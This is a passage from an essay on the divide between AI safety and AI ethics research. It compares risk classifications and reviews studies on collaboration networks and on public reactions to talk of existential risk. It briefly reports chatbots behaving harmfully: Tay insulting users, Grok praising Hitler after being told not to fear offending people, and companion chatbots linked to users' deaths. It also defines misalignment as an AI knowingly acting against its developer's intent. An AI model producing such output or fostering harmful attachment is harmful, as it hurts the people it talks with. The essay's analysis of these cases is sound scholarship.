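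Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, used the same crash to criticise Amodei and colleagues from the standpoint of present harms. Uber's managers could review how the people supervising its test cars behaved, but rarely did, and American investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe argued that defining an accident as a departure from the designer's intentions assumes those intentions were good. The definition also leaves out people the designer never consulted, such as pedestrians who had not agreed to take part in a road test.

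Quinn, whom Tay insulted, was in much the same position as those pedestrians, although the harm was far smaller. Raji and Dobbe's cases were cars, a cancer program and a film service, not chatbots. Their criticism is good evidence that the groups argued about blame, but writers from both groups blamed the same crash on the company's priorities rather than its software.

People who worried about catastrophe also argued among themselves about the word "accident". Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that the word "absolves" developers who should have known better, whatever their intentions. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that people do blame Boeing for its 737 MAX accidents, and that "structural" sounds more like an excuse because it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger called this a good point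 but still feared that talk of accidents would make people think developers only needed to be more careful, when competition was pushing them to be less careful.

Shah and Dafoe later helped write Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which divides risks into four kinds. In misuse, a user gets the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms the AI causes without realising it, and structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, no one of which could easily have prevented the harm. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, on the view that ordinary engineering practices such as testing can deal with most mistakes.

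The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) wrote the earlier counterpart for present harms, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which described 21 risks in six groups. They traced toxic language largely to the choice of training text, put malicious use in a separate group, and deliberately left out risks that depended on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away. Most of them worked at DeepMind, which also produced a list that concentrated on severe harm.

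Tay's output belongs in more than one category of each classification.

| Classification | Slogans that users dictated | The reply about Ricky Gervais | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | The repeat function, which may have worked exactly as Microsoft intended |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Toxic language or malicious use | Toxic language | Users supplied the slogans, so the training text does not explain them |
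| Google DeepMind | Misuse | Mistake | Microsoft's neglect of ordinary testing, which the paper takes to be the remedy |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Malicious use | Malfunction | The repeat function again, since nothing malfunctioned |

Tay's failure was mostly not structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, even though Twitter's culture and the commercial appeal of a large young audience both contributed. One company could have prevented most of the trouble by changing its filters, without waiting for competitors or Twitter to act.

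Bing's chatbot is a better example of a structural risk. Microsoft was racing Google to add chatbots to search, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". But Microsoft had received a warning from its supplier and could have chosen to wait. Shah thought that calling a risk "structural" could hide this sort of responsibility.

Failures are hardest to classify when the chatbot does roughly what its designer asked for. Google DeepMind defines both misuse and misalignment in relation to the developer's intentions. xAI told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, and its offensive behaviour partly followed from those instructions, though presumably nobody at xAI wanted it to praise Hitler. The deaths of people who had become attached to chatbots raise the same difficulty, because the attachment may be what the company was selling.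 The *International AI Safety Report* discusses companion chatbots under systemic risks, as a threat to people's autonomy. This avoids blaming users, but it also makes the harm sound more like a condition of society than the result of a company's decision.

### How far apart the groups are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the split between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 terms typical of one field or the other, then had a language model discard papers that did not belong. Of the 6,442 papers left, 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms, and fewer than one in ten used both.

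They report that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same field. A chain of up to five collaborations could connect 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. Researchers in the two fields are therefore further apart than chance would explain, though this difference is less dramatic than the 83.1% figure.

The headline figure is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed, meaning their work contained terms from both fields. With that many mixed authors, more than four-fifths of all collaborations are unlikely to be between pure specialists, unless the calculation excludes mixed authors or treats them differently. The "mixed" label is broad, though, since someone with nine papers on safety and one that also mentions fairness would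 qualify.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that the fields depend on a few well-connected people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than from the two fields.

On balance, the study is good evidence that the division is real but incomplete. It cannot test whether Tay contributed to it, because the data begin four years after Tay and record who collaborated but not why.

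### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Many researchers who study AI's present harms think talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. *Nature* took their side in a 2023 editorial, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). If they are right, the dispute is partly a competition for attention, and the two sides compete to explain chatbot failures.

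In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect the public's view of AI's dangers. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All participants then rated different dangers of AI.

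The frightening headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised estimates of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 of a point. In the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

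In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051), and the third and largest experiment found no such drop. The study's title therefore slightly overstates the findings, but a strong distracting effect on ordinary readers looks unlikely.

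However, the experiments showed people only five headlines, and members of the public do not decide which research gets funded. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. A government could neglect discrimination by algorithms even if every voter remained worried about it.

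Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the reasoning behind the complaint, including the claim that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and so distracts from present harms. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear, and ask why more investment would necessarily stop anyone from dealing with current harms.

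The existential risks of AI may get less news coverage than critics of that coverage suppose. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news stories and found that existential risks made up about 3.5% of the AI risks that a language model identified in them. A few prominent stories could still influence politicians more than this small share suggests.

### Older causes of the split

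None of these studies shows that blame for a chatbot divided the two groups, and Tay is unlikely to have started the division. Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about AI as a global risk in 2008, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Researchers on fairness in machine learning held their first dedicated workshop that year. Both subjects therefore had their own literature and meetings by the time Tay was released in March 2016.

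The two sides also had separate funding. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that a Future of Life Institute grant had supported one of them, Paul Christiano. The grant programme began in 2015, before Tay's release. Such funding gives researchers a reason to choose certain problems and colleagues, whatever they think about a particular failure.

AI safety and AI ethics also have different intellectual origins. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to philosophers who asked how people could control a superintelligent machine, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified goal, while an ethics researcher tends to look for inequalities its makers built into it. Roytburg and Miller conclude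 that separate conferences, departments and funding now do more to keep the groups apart than disagreements about ideas do.

These explanations can all be true, since funders tend to support institutions that share their ideas. Blame for chatbot failures probably played a smaller part, by giving each group a familiar example to interpret in its own way. Researchers could test this by asking people in each field why they entered it, or by comparing how each field's papers described Tay after 2016.

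More recent failures may be bringing the groups closer. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public campaigns, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested such messages on 1,063 people. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on harm from AI companion apps. The plans included training for crisis counsellors and a form for families to report what a chatbot had done.
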